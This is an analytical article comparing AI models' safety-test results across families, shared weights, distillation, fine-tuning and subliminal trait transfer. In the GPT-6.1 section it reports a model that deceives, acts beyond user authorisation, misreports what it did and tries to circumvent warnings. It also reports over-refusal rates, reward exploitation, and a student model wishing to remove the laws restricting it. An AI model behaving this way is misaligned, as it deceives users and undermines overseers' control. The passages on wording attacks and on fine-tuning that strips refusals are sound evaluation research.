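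The numbers support only the weaker claim that condition explains more of the variance in high-risk errors than family does. They don't show that condition matters more than the choice of model, because the 43% of variance that neither condition nor family explains includes all the differences between models of the same family. Condition's share also depends on which conditions the researchers included. In two of the six, an explanation from a clinician who knew the correct answer practically gave the model the answer, and the researchers themselves call clean evidence an upper bound, not something a hospital could deploy. The variance of the six condition means is about 13.3, but only about 0.8 without those two conditions, so the choice between the other four made little difference on average. If the remaining variation stayed the same, leaving out the two would reduce condition's share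 from 45% to under 5%, probably below that of family.

It could still matter a great deal for individual models. The researchers also measured dangerous overconfidence, meaning risky wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked repeatedly. With agentic retrieval, the rate was lower than closed-book for 14 of the 34 models and higher for 18, although the mean was 8.0% in both conditions.

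Family members' high-risk error rates were also closer together with clean evidence. The average standard deviation within a family fell from 3.8 points closed-book to 1.0. This may not mean the models became more alike, because the mean rate fell even more steeply (by 78%, compared with 74% for the spread) and rates near zero have little room to differ. As a proportion of the mean, the spread rose slightly, from about 32% to 38%. Much of the remaining spread may also be noise, since a rate of 2.6% on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. A hospital with evidence this good could worry less about which family member it bought, but it would also have little need for the model.

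### One set of weights, two products

Developers can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those safeguards.

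Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe screens the model's internal activity in all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. If the safeguards block a conversation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The safeguards activated throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in those tests, and Anthropic published cyber capability results only for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. Fable 5.1 doesn't fit neatly into the definition of a version as one set of weights with its safeguards, because a user may be talking to either of two sets. Switching to other models also made several scores slightly worse in Anthropic's behavioural audit, because those models were less well aligned, though they were also less capable of giving dangerous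 help.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds before a user's first message, can be enough to reorder models. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to five Claude models through the API, the interface that software developers use, without a system prompt. It then repeated the test on four of them with the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service. The production classifiers were off both times. The table shows the share of answers that Anthropic did not grade as harmless:

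| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not available there |

Fable 5.1 was the worst of the five models on the API and nearly tied for best on claude.ai. The system prompt changed its rate by 4.9 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models on the API. Anthropic also warns that scores for older models differ from those in its earlier system cards because it regularly updates the tests. Readers therefore can't safely compare a new model's score with one from an old card, even when the developer and test name are the same.

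Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, says users complained that Claude Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July 2026 after an export ban. An outside benchmarking group reportedly found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had already described such handoffs at the model's launch in June, so the classifier may have become stricter in July, or users may only have noticed it then. The blog is a weak source for the details, but Anthropic confirms that it uses this mechanism, and an evaluator who recorded only "Claude Fable 5" could not detect such a change.

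*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish results from both before and after safeguards are added. The first indicate how much harm is possible if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights, and the second show whether the safeguards work. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they approximated the first kind of result with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 15%. On compliance alone, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look about equally safe, but o1's safety depends more on its refusals because it could probably give better help if they failed.

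The case is strongest for models that anyone can download. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, for example, comes without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service. Developers of closed models may hesitate to publish detailed scores for dangerous capabilities. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* accepts a weaker minimum, where the developer states whether the model has crossed a threshold set in advance.

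### How large a gap is large enough?

Zhang's data suggest that a gap of about 10 points is enough to rank two models tested with the same requests, settings and safeguards. Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the 400 requests and counted how often at least two of the 12 wordings put a pair of models in a different order. This happened in no more than 1% of resamples for each of the eight pairs whose average gap was above 10 points, and in 11% to 84% for the seven pairs with smaller gaps. The threshold comes from six models and a test with unusually many copyright requests, so it may well be lower elsewhere.

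Averaging over several models reduces some of this variation. If the seed moves each model's rate by 1 point and each developer has four models, seeds add a standard error of only about 0.7 points to the gap between the developers' averages. The effect of the judge's wording may not shrink this way. If one developer's models tend to give hedged answers, a strict wording that counts those answers as harmful will raise all their rates together, and testing more of that developer's models won't reveal the problem.

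When evaluators used different judge instructions, the wording alone could produce a gap of more than 20 points between two developers, since it moved DeepSeek V3's own rate by 24 points. If the safeguards differ, no threshold for a meaningful gap is safe, because the filters moved DeepSeek-R1's score by 54 points. Judge wording is the easiest of these to check. The evaluator can have the judge relabel the same answers under several wordings and, as Zhang suggests, publish the range beside the headline rate.

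## Do models of one family behave alike in safety tests?

Models of one family sometimes behave alike in safety tests, but few studies have tested enough members of one family to show how often. Al Hasan and Biswas provide the most direct evidence. They audited 21 open models, including several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and found that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them. They therefore consider one snapshot representative of its post-training lineage. If so, an evaluator could test one Llama model and learn something useful about the rest.

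### Llama and Qwen across generations

The argument rests mainly on ToxiGen, a set of roughly 251,000 prompts about 13 demographic groups. Half of the prompts are toxic. The table gives the ToxiGen and OR-Bench results, in percentages, for every Llama and Qwen model in the audit. Llama-3.3-70B was the judge.

| Model | ToxiGen over-refusal | ToxiGen harmful compliance | OR-Bench over-refusal | OR-Bench harmful compliance |
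|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62 | 0.03 | 10.38 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08 | 0.05 | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61 | 0.11 | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 4.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 4.30 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.58 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.43 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

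Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama as conservative, with few unsafe answers and many needless refusals, and Qwen as more permissive. They attribute the difference to post-training, because each family seems to show the same tendency across model sizes and release dates.

Qwen models behave much alike on ToxiGen. Five models from three generations, with 7 to 72 billion weights, have over-refusal rates within 0.85 points of each other, so an evaluator could have used any one model's rate to predict the other four.

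Llama models don't all behave alike. Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate was 17.08% for Llama-3-8B, which came between the two. Llama-3.3-70B refused less than any of the Qwen models. On OR-Bench, it hardly ever refused harmless requests and gave unsafe help on 4.36% of harmful ones, a profile the audit calls permissive. The three Qwen-2.5 models each gave unsafe help on at most 0.16% of harmful requests.

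Llama-3.3-70B is also much larger than the other three Llama models, so its size may explain part of the difference. But over-refusal also fell among the smaller models, from 8.87% for Llama-2-7B to 2.80% for Llama-3-8B and 0.53% for Llama-3.1-8B on BOLD, a set of 7,201 harmless prompts. Meta may therefore have already made the change in post-training objectives that Al Hasan and Biswas warn about for future generations, during the period they studied.

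### What six models can show

To test whether the families differ, Al Hasan and Biswas used a one-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. Their result for over-refusal matches what the three Llama and three Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights give on ToxiGen:

$$F=\frac{88.8/1}{62.0/4}\approx5.73,\qquad p=0.07$$

Here 88.8 is the sum of squares between families and 62.0 is the sum within them. For harmful compliance, $p$ is 0.14. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they had few generations to work with. The over-refusal figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.61, but its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to over 0.99. The six results are therefore compatible with family explaining anything from none to almost all of the variation in over-refusal between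 models.

Adding the three larger models from the table weakens the evidence. $F$ falls to about 3.95 and $p$ rises to about 0.09, mainly because Llama-3.3-70B behaves more like a Qwen model.

As evidence that models in a family behave alike, the audit reports a variance of 0.12 for Qwen's over-refusal and less than 0.01 for both families' harmful compliance. It does not report the variance for Llama's over-refusal, but this works out to about 31, roughly 250 times Qwen's, which is a standard deviation of 5.6 points around a mean of 10.8%. The 95% prediction interval for a fourth Llama model's over-refusal rate, calculated on the log-odds scale, runs from about 0.7% to 63%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of 1.99% falls inside this interval, but the interval is so wide that almost any result would.

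The tiny variance in harmful compliance is also weak evidence. All six rates lie between 0.01% and 0.11%, and any three numbers in that range have a variance below 0.004. Llama's rate still almost quadrupled over three generations. Models from different developers look just as similar. Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-34B both had a rate of 0.02%, the same as two of the Qwen models. ToxiGen drew so few unsafe answers from most models that it could hardly have distinguished families.

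The choice of judge affected the measured rate more than the choice among these six models. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge. That gap of about one percentage point is ten times the range of the six models' rates.

### Same models, different family resemblance

Models in a family also differ in size, and *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) compared models on that basis. It tested two models each from the Llama-2, Mistral and Phi-3 families, as well as GPT-4o. Mistral 7B played the user, with one of 32 personalities, and tried to steer each conversation towards sexual content, violence or misinformation over at most five to seven turns. Each model went through 900 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any of its answers broke the harm policy.

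Jindal and colleagues found Llama-2 significantly safer than Mistral and Phi-3, and saw no trend with size. They also sent the opening requests alone, as single prompts. The table shows the share of prompts or conversations with a harmful answer:

| Model | Single prompt | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.56% | 3.80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.90% | 2.57% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.15% | 9.83% |
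| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral family) | 2.02% | 8.16% |
| Phi-3 mini | 4.47% | 8.27% |
| Phi-3 medium | 3.46% | 8.49% |

These rates give an intraclass correlation of about 0.93 for whole conversations, compared with about 0.07 for the same six models on single prompts. The main reason for the difference is Mixtral, which looks as safe as Llama-2 on single prompts but almost as unsafe as Mistral 7B in longer conversations. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could conclude that families matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which test it was.

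Both correlations are very uncertain because each family has only two models, so its spread is estimated from a single difference. The high value also depends heavily on Llama-2. The Mistral and Phi-3 averages for whole conversations, 9.0% and 8.4%, are closer to each other than the two Mistral models are. The two Llama-2 models had low rates but also refused in 50% and 54% of conversations, compared with 14% to 26% for the other four models.

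The finding about size is less general than it sounds. GPT-4o, which Jindal and colleagues treat as the largest model, ranked in the middle, but that comparison is across families. Within families, the larger model did better in conversation in two of the three pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five model series on *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of medical ethics, and larger models scored as safer in all five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, differences within a family are partly predictable, and an evaluator who has tested the small model may be able to predict that the large one will score as safer. An unadjusted family average would still make large models look less safe than they are and small ones look safer.

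Testing more models per family would give a better estimate of the variation within a family. The clinical study in the previous section included about five models per family, and its closed-book error rates still varied within families.

### Families with only one tested member

A family label can also stand for a single model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, studied whether models become less safe when someone words a harmful request more concretely. They wrote an abstract and a more specific version of each of 120 high-risk requests, without adding instructions that a criminal could use. Each of 25 models first described the intent behind a prompt, then answered the same prompt as an ordinary assistant. The main comparison includes only pairs in which the model understood the intent of both versions, so a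 drop in safety is unlikely to come from misunderstanding.

Across the 2,335 remaining pairs, the specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 points and raised unsafe cooperation by 10.7 points. A safety score from 0 (unsafe help) to 4 (refusal with a safe alternative) fell by 0.44 on average. Wang and colleagues report that the score fell by 2.295 points for the Gemma family, 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for GLM. They take this difference as a sign that sensitivity to wording depends on a model's safety training and safeguards.

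"Gemma" here is one model, Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the study's 13 family labels cover only one model, including the four with the largest drops (Gemma, Baichuan, Falcon and Phi). The study can't measure variation within those eight families, so a reader can't tell whether the Gemma drop is typical of the family or specific to this model. The "Llama" entry is Hermes 3, which another developer, Nous, made from Llama 3.1 8B, so its result may be weak evidence about Meta's own safety training. Two of the four "DeepSeek" models are distilled models built on Qwen.

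Qwen has six models in the study and GLM has three, so their averages are better supported, but an average change can still be near zero when one model became safer and another became less safe. The average change also doesn't measure how safe the models are, since a model that refuses both versions of a request and a model that helps with both will each show no change.

The safety score is a rough measure. On 400 responses that included many borderline cases, its automated labels matched the human consensus only 40.4% of the time, compared with about 77% for the refusal and unsafe cooperation labels. Gemma's result doesn't depend on the safety score, because its refusal rate also fell by 70 points and its unsafe cooperation rose by 54. Safety score differences of a tenth of a point between other families are much less trustworthy.

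Gemma-2-9B also appears in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, where its harmful compliance rate rounds to 0.00% on all three benchmarks with toxic prompts. By this measure, it is among the safest models audited. An evaluator would have to choose between the two results before generalising from this model to its family.

### When the judge or the question writer is a relative

Models now label most answers in safety tests and write many of the prompts, and they often come from the same families as the models being tested. A biased judge can make models of one family appear to behave alike when they don't.

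Suppose two families each have one model with a true harmful compliance rate of 10% and one with 12%. The judge belongs to one of the families and misses a third of the unsafe answers from that family's models. The measured rates are then 6.7% and 8% for that family and remain correct for the other. The difference between the family averages rises from zero to 3.7 percentage points, and the intraclass correlation rises from zero to about 0.8. As with a judge's wording, testing more models would not reveal the mistake.

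*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured student models trained on data from the judge or a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was hardest to detect where the judgement was subjective. The experiments tested which answers judges prefer, not whether they recognise harm, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety tests. But deciding whether a hedged or partial answer counts as unsafe is also subjective, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that their judges disagreed mostly about such answers.

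The study used judges from two families, Llama and Qwen, to reduce this risk, but those are also the two families whose stability it measured, and its main results use only the Llama judge. This probably matters little for over-refusal, because the two judges' rates correlated at 0.990, but for harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356.

The tenfold difference in Llama-3.1-8B's rate is what one would expect if the Llama judge favoured its relative, but also if the Qwen judge were simply stricter with everyone. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs both judges' rates for both families. If $h(M,J)$ is the harmful compliance rate that judge $J$ gives to models from family $M$, the relevant quantity is

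$$B=\big[h(\text{Llama},\text{Qwen})-h(\text{Llama},\text{Llama})\big]-\big[h(\text{Qwen},\text{Qwen})-h(\text{Qwen},\text{Llama})\big]$$

The first bracket is how much stricter the Qwen judge is with Llama models, and the second is how much stricter it is with Qwen models. If it is equally strict with both, $B$ is zero. A positive $B$ suggests favouritism, although the comparison should use log-odds when the rates are very different.

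Human labels could also settle the question, but the audit's human check is hard to interpret. One of the two researchers reviewed 50 XSTest cases in which the judges supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those totals are possible only if the judges gave the same label in at least 38 of the 50 cases, which contradicts the description of the sample.

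SAGE has a similar overlap, since GPT-4o was both a judge and a tested model. Jindal and colleagues checked its judgements against those of three human experts and found good agreement, but overall agreement wouldn't show whether GPT-4o scored its own answers more leniently.

A related question writer can have the opposite effect. For JMedEthicBench, four models from the Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote conversations that lead step by step to a request violating the guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two judges scored the answers from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. Liu and colleagues then checked whether models do better on conversations from their own family. They adjusted the score $s_{mq}$ of model $m$ on question $q$ for the model's average and the question's average:

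$$e_{mq}=s_{mq}-\bar s_m-\bar s_q$$

For each family, Liu and colleagues compared adjusted scores on 300 questions written by a model from the same family with those on 300 questions written by other models. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on questions from their own family ($p<0.001$). The differences for Gemini (−0.05) and Qwen (−0.09) were not significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that familiarity gave no family an advantage and that Claude's high overall scores are, if anything, underestimates.

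Claude may be especially vulnerable to attacks by a related model, or the result may reflect its high scores. Claude models averaged 8.81 out of 10, so they had little room to improve on easy questions. Suppose the questions from Claude were easier for every model, and raised the typical model's score from 5 to 7 but Claude's only from 8.5 to 9.5. After the adjustment for difficulty, Claude would appear to do a point worse on them. Comparing Claude's unadjusted scores on the two sets of questions would help show whether this happened.

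Liu and colleagues excluded the two judging models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, from the main evaluation but included GPT-4o-mini's relatives, such as GPT-5. The GPT family had the second-highest average score, 8.75. Favouritism by GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to explain much of that, because the other judge was not a GPT model and the two judges' average scores for the 22 models correlated at 0.975. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out bias from shared training lineage, even where the models that helped build the test were different versions from the ones they tested.

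### Two models called GPT-6.1

In September 2026, two OpenAI models with the same generation number had very different results in the company's own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to act beyond what users had authorised. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. One day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as more reliable at respecting safety constraints than GPT-6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

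Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of OpenAI's figures:

| Model | Failures in a computer-use stress test | Attempts to circumvent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

The article calls the last model only "Astra", a name it also uses for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The figures are almost certainly for GPT-6 Astra, the released model that OpenAI compares Sol with, but a reader could easily attribute them to GPT-6.1 Astra.

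Within the GPT-6 generation, Sol failed the stress test about seven times as often as Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on these tests than GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope. Neither the change in Sol nor the behaviour of the earlier Astra would have correctly predicted how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did look alike on one measure, since OpenAI observed no attempts by any of them to bypass an automated safety reviewer. However, as with harmful compliance on ToxiGen, a test on which every model scores zero can't show how much they differ.

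OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have shown problems on different tests from the ones where GPT-6.1 Sol improved. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a failure rate for Astra, the shelved model. Astra was worse than its predecessor but may still have been safer than Sol, and OpenAI may have held it to a stricter standard because it was more capable.

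## What do models inherit from a base or teacher model?

Shared ancestry often doesn't predict whether models will refuse harmful requests, because developers create most refusal behaviour in post-training, and anyone who trains a model further can weaken or replace it. Some other traits can pass from a teacher to a student even through training data unrelated to them, usually most strongly when both models started from the same base. Evaluators might still do better to group models by ancestry than by name, since a shared name is a weak guide to how a model behaves.

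### Where safety behaviour comes from

A model gets most of its knowledge from its first training run, including any dangerous knowledge in the training text. Developers don't usually train the model to refuse requests at this stage, but it may still learn to refuse some if the text includes answers from older chatbots, as DeepSeek's web training data did.

Because most refusals come from post-training, two models with the same base can differ considerably. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares them on 1,120 questions that DeepSeek wrote in Chinese and translated into English. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without DeepSeek's external filters:

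| Type of question | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Crime | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| All | 17.6% | 25.2% |

R1 is clearly worse than V3 on crime and harm to people, while the differences on discrimination and ethics could be due to chance. V3's results would therefore have predicted R1's well for discrimination but badly for harm to people. R1 may be worse because its safety training was short. DeepSeek used its reward models, including one trained on 106,000 prompts to recognise unsafe answers, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. It had found that using them for longer could teach the model to exploit flaws in the rewards.

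In distillation, the student learns from the particular samples it receives, so one teacher can produce both cautious and permissive students. *RealSafe-R1* describes an attempt to make DeepSeek's distilled models safer. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 explicitly when to refuse, collected 15,000 of its reasoning samples and trained the distilled models on them. Both the original students and the retrained ones learned from DeepSeek-R1, so an evaluator could not predict from the teacher's name alone how cautious a student would be.

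A merged model's results can differ from the average of its parents' results. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 7B Math Distill Sens* page reports results for a merge of DeepSeek's 7B student with the student's own base. The student averages 69.4% accuracy with answers of 2,826 tokens, and the base averages 45.3% with 755 tokens. The merged model reaches 66.9% with 701 tokens, so it is nearly as accurate as the student and its answers are slightly shorter than the base's. If safety behaves similarly, the average of the parents' harmful compliance rates would be a poor estimate of the merged model's rate.

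### DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B

In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, two related models differed sharply on OR-Bench. The model listed as DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe help on 29.71% of the 655 harmful prompts (about 195), while Qwen-2.5-7B did so on 0.16% (about one).

The 7B DeepSeek model is almost certainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The audit calls the larger one "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B", which supports this. DeepSeek built the 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas the Qwen-2.5-7B model in the audit is one that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The two models are therefore related, but neither was built from the other.

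The 32B models make a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek built its student directly on the general base model Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba's own Qwen-2.5-32B presumably comes from the same base.

| Model in the audit | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 12.44% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.80% |
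| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 15.69% | 6.44% | 0.13% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.17% |

The 95% margin of error for the 32B student's OR-Bench rate is 2.8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. A common base doesn't guarantee similar harmful compliance. Grouping these four models by the company that finished them gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 for harmful compliance on OR-Bench. Grouping them by Qwen model size, as a stand-in for the base, gives a negative estimate, which analysts would report as zero. In this sample, the base doesn't help predict the rate, but four models are far too few for a general estimate.

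DeepSeek started from Qwen base models that had not yet been through Alibaba's safety training, so the contrast doesn't show that distillation destroyed that training. A more likely explanation is that DeepSeek added little safety training of its own. It gave the students only supervised fine-tuning, while R1 also went through a later stage that rewarded harmlessness. About three quarters of the students' training samples were reasoning problems, and the examples DeepSeek gives of the rest include writing, factual questions and translation but not refusals.

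To find out whether distillation removes existing safety training, an evaluator should compare Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had such training, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built from it. The audit includes Meta's model but not DeepSeek's.

The contrast also can't separate the effect of DeepSeek as a company from that of DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher, because both students have the same developer and teacher. Hugging Face's OpenR1-Distill-7B could help, because it has the same teacher and nearly the same base but a different developer. If it also complied with about 30% of harmful prompts, the cause would probably be the training recipe, which any company could use. A much lower rate would be harder to interpret, because Hugging Face used only mathematics, coding and science samples and the difference could come from DeepSeek's other data.

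### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a released model for their own purpose, with no intention of changing its safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the safety of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They fine-tuned each model separately on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. Each dataset had 14,624 examples. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment, in which Llama learned from its own answers, brought the total to 150 saved models.

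The safety test was SORRY-Bench, which measures the share of 440 harmful requests, in 44 categories, that a model fulfills. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for every combination, by an amount that varied with the model, the dataset, the number of passes and the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models that were trained on Dolly for four passes and differed only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests.

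That 9-point range overstates the effect of the training seed, because the test used temperature 0.7, which adds randomness to the answers. With 440 requests, that randomness alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2 points, so five scores would typically span up to about 5 points. Fraser and colleagues also picked this range because it was the widest of many. Still, an evaluator who tested one fine-tuned copy could easily be several points off for another copy with the same base, data and settings.

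The rise is also hard to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the base versions. If they used the base versions, there was little safety training to lose. A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, so some of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the original answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, then trained that model on them. Fulfilment ended only slightly above its original level, and with the Dolly questions it fell at first. They conclude that new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes most of the loss of safety. But a base model trained on its own poor answers would learn little about how to answer, which could also explain the result.

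Fraser and colleagues review earlier work that gives better evidence that fine-tuning can undo real safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, and both gave more harmful answers afterwards. When Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat and a Mistral model on deliberately harmful examples, refusals of unsafe instructions fell from 100% to about 1%.

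OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after the training. The same data can therefore make one company's model less safe and appear to make another's safer, depending on who runs the fine-tuning. In either case, a base model's score can't substitute for the scores of its fine-tuned descendants.

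### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, a model could learn its behaviour from the visible content of its training data. **Subliminal learning** is the transfer of a trait through data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. In the standard experiment, which *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes:

1. The experimenter gives a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls."
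2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student that starts from the same base as the teacher trains on the remaining sequences, without seeing the instruction.

The student often names owls as its favourite animal afterwards, and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change $d$ gives the teacher its trait. On a number prompt, their outputs then differ by roughly $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

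$$\Delta=\eta J^{\top}Jd,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta=\eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee would not hold if the student started from different weights, because its outputs would respond differently. Even with the same starting weights, the student may not visibly acquire the trait, since the step may be too small or may mostly affect other behaviour.

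In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the common start matters. They used Pythia and OLMo, two sets of small research models. Some of these models share their initial random weights, and some share their training text. They compared each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did and, for those students only, the median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

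| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: random starting weights, but not order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same base model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: random starting weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 points |
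| OLMo: the text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would put only a few per cent of students above every control, so some transfer occurred even between unrelated models. But it was far stronger when teacher and student had the same base model. Sharing only the random starting weights increased transfer noticeably in Pythia but not at all in OLMo, so it isn't clear how closely two different bases must match for transfer to be stronger.

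Part of the signal is in how often a biased teacher begins its sequences with each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

For safety, the most relevant results are from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They instructed a teacher to be evil, had it produce restricted data on unrelated tasks and removed explicit traces of the trait. They then tested the students on 300 prompts, with language models and people as judges:

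| Student's training data | Unsafe answers, AI judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control, from a normal teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When the students were asked for a wish, the control student's answers were knowledge or an end to hunger, while the answer from the student trained on 40,000 examples was to eliminate the laws that restricted it. The trait grew steadily with the number of examples, so a developer who audits a small trial run could miss a trait that appears at full scale. In a separate experiment on preferences, Dong and colleagues kept the amount of training constant and varied only the number of different examples. More variety still strengthened the trait, so repetition alone can't explain the rise.

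Subliminal learning is less dependable than these figures suggest. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when an instruction gave the teacher its trait. Transfer failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time.

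Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million of them. Dong and colleagues also used LoRA, so their unsafe students don't show what would happen in a large distillation run that updates every weight.

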